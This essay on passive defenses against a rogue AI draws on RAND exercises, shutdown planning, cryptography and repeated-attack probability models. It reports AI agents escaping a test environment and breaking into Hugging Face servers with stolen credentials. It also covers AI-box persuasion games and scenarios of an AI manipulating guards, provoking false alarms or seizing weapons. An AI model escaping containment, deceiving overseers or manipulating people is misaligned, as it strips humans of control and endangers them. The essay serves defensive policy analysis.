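Some defenses against a rogue AI would work even if nobody made a decision during the attack. Whether people should rely on them is a separate question. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Human decisions will come too late, because a rogue AI acts quickly and is hard to identify, and because defenders need authority before they can act.
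2. Some important defenses don't depend on a decision during the attack.
3. Those defenses hold against an attacker far more capable than people.
4. Holding out is enough, or it gains time for something that is.

If all four premises are true, governments and companies should put much of their effort into standing measures. The argument doesn't cover all passive defense, since sirens and evacuations also need timely decisions. Its premises come from people who disagree with one another, and some who doubt that humans could react in time also doubt that any defense would hold.

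### Whether decisions would come too late

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise is the closest thing to a rehearsal. In each of its four runs, 11 to 14 people spent two hours playing the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US President on national security, while a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. They responded to a fictional attack on Los Angeles, set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the researchers told them to assume that technology and world politics had hardly changed.

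The exercise had two turns, and the players learned only in the second that AI agents were responsible. In both turns, they discussed options their fictional staffs had prepared. Notetakers recorded the discussions, and RAND analysts compared the notes.

Smith and colleagues report that every group wanted to shut down the infected machines but doubted that the government could do it. Officials would need to know which robots and control systems were in use and get help from the companies that made and ran them, some of which were abroad. After learning that an AI was responsible, every group also wanted to attack it but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. They had no rules of engagement for such an opponent. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications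 needed to organize a response.

Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the second turn. But the exercises don't measure how quickly governments decide. The players didn't have to persuade a real President or carry anything out, and only 17 of the 50 were current or former officials. One run had a single official and 11 analysts. The results are better evidence that the United States lacks plans and tools than that its leaders would act too slowly with them.

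Gruetzemacher gives a more general reason to expect delay. He sorts responses into classes by how much damage they would do. The mildest would at most isolate a single data center, the next would disrupt networks and computing on a larger scale, and the most severe would shut down power and industry. He would require approval from a higher authority at each step, and for the most severe class he wants extremely strong evidence and the highest political approval. But he concedes that leaders may be unlikely to get such evidence quickly.

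Acting against a rogue AI is easiest just after it escapes, when it still depends on computers that people can identify. Gruetzemacher calls this period the self-exfiltration window. Defenders also have the least evidence then, and the weakest case for drastic action.

Friendly AI systems could react faster than people, but people might not let them. Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that good AGIs (artificial general intelligences, which can do roughly any intellectual work that people can) would often fail to stop bad ones. Byrnes thinks that attack may be easier than defense, that people may not trust even a good AGI enough to let it act freely, and that responsible owners would be reluctant to use one aggressively.

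The law also discourages active defense. A rogue AI can copy itself to any computer it breaks into, but a security company's AI can't lawfully break into the same computer to delete the copy unless the owner agrees or a court allows it, as one did for the Coreflood takedown. Lawful defenders do have advantages, including money, public trust and cooperation from police and data center companies. Legislators could give defensive AIs wider powers, but an AI with permission to enter everyone's computers would be a serious danger if it malfunctioned or fell into the wrong hands.

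The best objection to the premise is that people can make most of the decision in advance. Air defense commanders already do this when they delegate engagement authority to a missile battery. A government could likewise authorize network operators in advance to cut off any machine that behaves in certain ways. For the worst case, Gruetzemacher suggests that the people who control the infrastructure shut it down by default if nobody can reach them with other orders. He generally rejects automatic triggers for shutting down a whole country's power, because a false alarm would be catastrophic, but he would consider triggers with extreme thresholds in case the AI had already crippled people's ability to respond.

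Advance decisions shorten the wait for permission, but someone or something still has to notice the attack, and the record of detection isn't encouraging. According to ABC News, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet from what the company called a "highly isolated" test environment and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had asked them to practice advanced hacking and had loosened their restrictions for this, yet the company still took about a week to learn what they had done.

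Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counts three major incidents of agents escaping their software enclosures by September 2026. The article objects to the word "rogue" as an unhelpful way of treating software like a person. That objection is fair for these incidents, because the agents weren't known to be working against humanity. For the same reason, the incidents provide little evidence of how fast a hostile AI would attack. Nobody has measured that, because no AI has tried to do large-scale damage.

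The time people would have also depends on the kind of attack. An AI that spreads malicious software might need minutes or hours, while one that needs robots and factories would have to build or seize them first, which could take months. Even a slow attack could succeed if the AI prepared it in secret. The premise is therefore most plausible for cyberattacks and for anything an AI could prepare unnoticed, and less so for an open military buildup.

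### Defenses that don't wait for a decision

Passive defenses against a rogue AI include removing software, using links that only send data outward, formally verifying code, keeping air filters running, installing mechanical interlocks and storing food at home. Each protects against only some kinds of attack. Other defenses, such as fixed limits and expiring permits for AI chips, are still proposals.

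The "no-regret" measures that RAND's players drew up included stronger cyberdefenses, but also isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised and neutralizing dangerous robots and vehicles. Somebody has to order the last two during the attack, so counting them would make the list of passive defenses look longer than it is. Leaders can take no-regret measures without identifying the attacker, but they may still have to detect the attack and act in time.

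Another objection is that people may also be too slow to build standing measures. The US Air Force put off building shelters for years with no enemy rushing it. Gruetzemacher considers resilience politically easier than slowing AI development, because work on security and infrastructure can start immediately. But his plan begins with experts listing every condition necessary for people to regain control, and he doesn't know which organization could manage such a project. He also notes that no country has acted on research into feeding people after a global catastrophe.

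Governments might build some of these defenses for reasons unrelated to rogue AI. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management belong at the core of a competitive national AI strategy. A country that adopted this view would protect its networks and supplies to stay ahead of its rivals, which would also give it some protection against a rogue AI. It probably wouldn't pay for measures useful only against a rogue AI, such as chips that stop working without a permit.

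Building defenses slowly is still a smaller problem than making decisions slowly during an attack. An engineer can find and correct a mistake in a power plant's one-way link, and a government that doesn't fund the work this year can fund it next year. This argument holds only if the attack is still some years away.

### Whether the defenses would hold

A shelter that stops one generation of bombs may not stop the next, and an AI might become far more capable than any human attacker. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called the Hugging Face attack "a warning shot to not make them smarter". Vermeer and Heitzenrater read the book as concluding that people have no tools that could reliably save them from such an AI.

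Vermeer and Heitzenrater disagree, and treat a superintelligent AI as an extreme version of a problem security engineers already know. Engineers start with primitives, building blocks whose strength comes from mathematics or physics. They combine these into protocols, add practices that people can follow, and state exactly what they assume the attacker can do. A superintelligence could be better than people at every skill and still be unable to finish a calculation that needs more computing power than it has, or to extract information from a signal that doesn't contain it.

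In one example, two people, Alice and Bob, exchange a secret message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. AIvan's abilities grow step by step, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, and the defenders add a layer of protection each time. They move the keys offline, put the equipment inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, switch to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the message.

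A one-time pad works even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. Suppose the message is the digit 7 and the random key is 5. Alice adds them, drops the tens and sends 2. Bob, who has the same key, subtracts 5 and gets 7 back. AIvan sees only the 2, which could be a 7 with the key 5, a 3 with the key 9, or any other digit with a key of its own. Since all ten keys are equally likely, seeing the 2 doesn't change the odds of any message:

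P(message | what AIvan sees) = P(message)

Ordinary encryption gives a weaker guarantee than the one-time pad. A common kind uses 256-bit keys, and a machine that tried 10³⁰ keys a second would need about 10³⁹ years on average to find the right one. But a very capable AI might find a shortcut that avoids trying the keys, and nobody has proved that there isn't one. No such shortcut exists for the one-time pad, as long as the key is random and secret and Alice uses it only once.

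That condition depends on people. In the 1940s a Soviet office took a wartime shortcut and printed some of its one-time pads twice. The mathematics was sound, but the duplicates let American codebreakers eventually read parts of about 3,000 messages.

The strongest reply to Vermeer and Heitzenrater is that an attacker can use people to get around mathematical defenses. Stuxnet probably got into Iran's isolated computers this way, and a metal enclosure can't stop a person from walking out with a note. Even a very slow link may be enough to leak a key, since a 256-bit key is only as long as 32 letters of text.

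Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, tested this human weakness in the early 2000s. He played a captive AI in text chats with volunteers who had agreed to keep it locked up, and in three of five games he persuaded the volunteer to let him out. The games involved no real AI or danger, and Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so they are weak evidence about whether an AI could persuade a guard at a nuclear plant. Still, an AI might be more persuasive than Yudkowsky, and it could talk to many guards.

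Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that persuasion can fail or be noticed, and that splitting a secret among several people makes persuasion harder still. One way to split a secret code is to choose a random straight line whose height at zero is the code, then give each officer a different point on the line. One point reveals nothing about the code, because a line through it can have any height at zero. Two points determine the line and therefore the code. With a curve instead of a line, the designer can require three or more officers.

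If an AI had a one in ten chance of persuading each officer, independently of the others, its chance of persuading all three at a site would be one in a thousand. But if it could try a hundred sites, with three different officers at each, its chance of succeeding at one or more would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 percent. As with the two-person rule, one forgery might also fool all the officers at a site.

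An AI seeking a weapon might need only one site. If a single stolen or newly built weapon let it kill one percent of humanity and frighten everyone else into obeying, it wouldn't need to defeat every defense. Against that plan, a country that secures nine out of ten dangerous facilities may gain very little. The world would have to secure nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, power plants, water supplies and millions of connected vehicles, and it can't rely on cryptography against a kind of weapon that nobody has thought of. Passive defense works best where partial success still helps, such as by reducing the number of people a virus infects, and worst where one failure is decisive.

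Hardening also takes years, as the estimates for chip permits suggest. If AI went from roughly human abilities to far greater ones within months, the defenses would still be under construction.

Vitalik Buterin challenges the assumption behind that worry, that the defenders do not improve their defenses. His *My response to AI 2027* replies to a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, in which a superhuman AI covers much of the world in factories and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the same scenario, medicine cures cancer and aging by 2029. Buterin thinks that if the strongest AI could turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest AI could put filters, lamps and sensors in people's buildings.

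He expects software to favor the defender in the long run. If everyone has access to AI that finds flaws and checks proofs, developers can remove the flaws before they release a program. He thinks some flaws will persist, either because developers don't know exactly what people want a program to do or because companies would rather add features than security to unimportant software. He argues that neither kind should let an attacker take over the systems that keep people alive.

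Buterin suggests a similar defense against persuasion, in which people could have their own AI, running on their own devices, that warns them when someone is trying to manipulate them. A superhuman persuader would then face a person helped by a slightly weaker AI. Getting such tools to everyone quickly would be very hard, but he thinks it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and some company staff to have them.

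The argument works only if the leading AI doesn't control the authorities responsible for physical security, can't disable every country's defenses at once, and doesn't control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. Buterin calls his arguments speculative and says they are more convincing if AI develops slowly, and that defense is unrealistic if one party gets far ahead of everyone else. So he and his opponents disagree largely about how far ahead the strongest AI would be of the next strongest, and whether the next strongest would be on humanity's side.

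Using friendly AI to build defenses avoids part of the problem that Byrnes raises. People may not trust an AI to hunt through other people's computers, but having it write a program and a proof that the program is correct requires much less trust, because a small, well-tested checker can verify the proof. Installing an air filter also doesn't raise the legal problems of breaking into a stranger's computer. Byrnes still doubts that better cybersecurity or a more resilient society would be enough.

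Buterin gives another reason to favor passive measures, one that would hold even if people could decide in time. He prefers defenses that "armor the sheep" to ones that hunt the wolves, partly because a powerful AI could take over a centralized defense and use it to attack. A system that can shut down any computer in the country is a weapon for whoever controls it. If an AI took control of a hospital's air filters and turned them off, the patients would be no worse off than if the hospital had never bought them.

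### Holding out against repeated attempts

Suppose the defenses do hold, and an attack by a rogue AI has only a 2 percent chance of success. If the attack fails and the AI survives, it can try again. The chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds follows the same formula as the chance of finding at least one software flaw:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where *p* is the chance for a single attempt. With *p* at 2 percent, the chance passes one half at the 35th attempt and reaches 64 percent at the 50th.

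| Chance of success per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 50 attempts | After 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |

If a stronger defense makes each attempt by an AI a tenth as likely to succeed, the AI can make about ten times as many attempts before the total risk to people is the same. This improvement is worth much more if each attempt takes the AI a year to prepare than if it can make a thousand attempts in an afternoon, as it can against a login screen.

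The AI's attempts to breach a defense are unlikely to be independent. Suppose the defenders are 98 percent sure that a verified program has no flaw, and that if it has one, the AI will find it immediately. The total risk is then 2 percent whether the AI makes one attempt or fifty. This is another advantage of defenses that leave no flaws to find, because repeated attempts don't weaken them.

Gruetzemacher warns that an AI that restarts after a failed attempt would know more than before, which can increase the risk. If each failure added one percentage point to its chance of success on the next attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts would be 49 percent instead of 18. Defenders also learn, and if they halved the AI's chance after every failure by repairing whatever nearly gave way, its total chance would never exceed 4 percent, however often it tried. But people have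 to study the attack and make the repairs between attempts, so this protection again depends on human decisions, though they would have days or months to make them instead of minutes.

The other way to limit the risk is to remove the AI. Suppose that after each failed attempt the defenders have a chance *q* of finding and destroying every copy. The chance that the AI ever succeeds is then

p ÷ (p + q − pq)

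If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success (*p*) and there is no chance of removing the AI, it eventually succeeds. A 10 percent chance of removal after each failure cuts its overall chance of success to 17 percent, and a 50 percent chance cuts it to 4 percent. Even an unreliable way of removing the AI would therefore greatly reduce the risk to people protected by a strong defense.

An AI might also decide not to attack. Buterin thinks that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, since it would have much to lose. Gruetzemacher also expects deterrence, but thinks it depends on the AI believing that people would carry out drastic shutdowns. He concedes that an AI about to be replaced by a newer model might take large risks, because it would lose everything by waiting. Deterrence would also do little to stop agents like those at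 Hugging Face if they never consider the consequences of being caught.

### Ways to remove a rogue AI

If a rogue AI spread around the world, defenders would need a way to remove it everywhere. Vermeer (2025) examined several possible methods in the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He considered only measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, so he left out local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centers.

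One option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the ground. The resulting electromagnetic pulse can reach 50,000 volts per meter, so a wire one centimeter long might pick up 500 volts, enough to destroy small electronic parts. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and data centers are probably well shielded. The strongest part of the pulse also covers only about 100,000 square kilometers. By Vermeer's rough estimate, it would take 50 to 100 warheads to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The warheads would have to explode at intervals because the atmosphere needs time to recover.

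The attack would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. The pulse could also damage the power grids that people depend on, while the AI survived on shielded machines or restored itself from backups. Nobody can find out how well the method works without trying it. Vermeer concludes that the method may not be a viable option.

Shutting down the internet would keep the AI from spreading and from coordinating its copies. The largest network companies announce to other networks which addresses they can reach. If they all withdrew those announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need control of nearly all these companies, and most are probably based outside the United States.

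The directory that turns website names into numerical addresses is an easier target, because 12 organizations, nine of them based in the United States, run its 13 main servers. If these servers were shut down, most lookups would probably fail only after about a day, because other computers keep copies of the directory. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, so it needs the names much less than people do.

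Governments could also disconnect cables. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and over 600 existing or planned undersea cables, but Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and certain groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private cables would still carry some traffic. None of these methods would delete the AI from the computers it already occupied, and people would have to search for it without the internet.

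Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work, though they don't exist yet. He describes "digital vermin", programs that would break into computers, copy themselves and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. They would have to keep rewriting themselves to survive the rogue AI's countermeasures, and Vermeer is unsure that they could. A "hunter/killer AI" would instead search for the rogue AI's copies and delete them. It would need to be good at hacking, strong enough to beat the rogue AI, and still under human control. Vermeer suspects these requirements conflict, because an AI under tight human control may lose to one without any restrictions. However, the hunter's owners could give it entire data centers, an important advantage over a rogue AI that had to gather computing power from machines it had broken into.

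Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide. He recommends above all preventing the situation, and also planning with other countries in advance, which would make more targeted responses possible. Gruetzemacher writes that replacing the infected networks and computers, and never reconnecting the old ones, would be nearly certain to work, but he doubts that governments would do it unless the disaster had nearly destroyed humanity.

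Byrnes draws the more drastic conclusion that the only feasible ways to stop out-of-control AGIs may be to forcibly prevent anyone from creating AGI, to rely on friendly AGIs that people can't correct or switch off, or to build an enormous defense system after a first catastrophe. He considers all three unlikely. Someone who accepts his view would see passive defense as at best a way to survive that first catastrophe.

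### What the extra time is worth

Cold War leaders planned to retaliate after surviving a first strike, and submarines let them take their time doing so. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) adapt this idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They worry that the race to build AGI could end in war if the United States and its rivals expect the winner to gain a lasting advantage. They propose making the American AI industry resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that the United States would be safer whichever country built AGI first.

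Their strategy concerns rival states, and only part of it applies to a rogue AI. Leaders who know that their country can survive an attack have less reason to panic, whoever the attacker is. But the submarines prevented war because they could destroy things that Soviet leaders valued. Defenders may be able to threaten only the computers that a rogue AI runs on, and Vermeer's study suggests they would have trouble carrying out that threat.

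A surviving AI could also use the time to grow stronger. A country whose power grid no AI can hack would still need an army if an AI controlled robot factories in much larger economies. Time helps the defenders only if they use it better than the AI does, for example by shutting down its data centers while people still control the electricity supply.

Gruetzemacher's case for resilience concerns just this step. If a country has enough food, medicine and backup power to get through a shutdown, its leaders will be more willing to order one when they need to. The effect is easy to see in a simplified calculation. Let *H* be the harm the AI would do if nobody stopped it, *C* the harm from the shutdown, and *s* the chance that the shutdown works. A shutdown does more good than harm on average if the probability that the threat is real is greater than

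C ÷ (s × H)

Suppose a shutdown is certain to work but would do a fifth as much harm as the AI. Leaders should then order it once they are 20 percent sure the threat is real. If stored food and spare generators reduced the harm from a shutdown to a twentieth of the AI's, 5 percent would be enough. Leaders would probably reach 5 percent sooner, perhaps while the AI still had few copies. If the shutdown worked only half the time, both thresholds would double.

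Nobody has tested whether real leaders would behave this way, and they might hesitate to cause certain harm however good the odds were. The lower threshold also means more mistakes. If leaders acted whenever an accurate estimate reached 5 percent, 19 of every 20 shutdowns would be responses to a threat that didn't exist. The country could tolerate that only if its preparations made each shutdown mild. An AI might also provoke false alarms on purpose, so that the public would be tired of shutdowns and supplies would be used up by the time it attacked.
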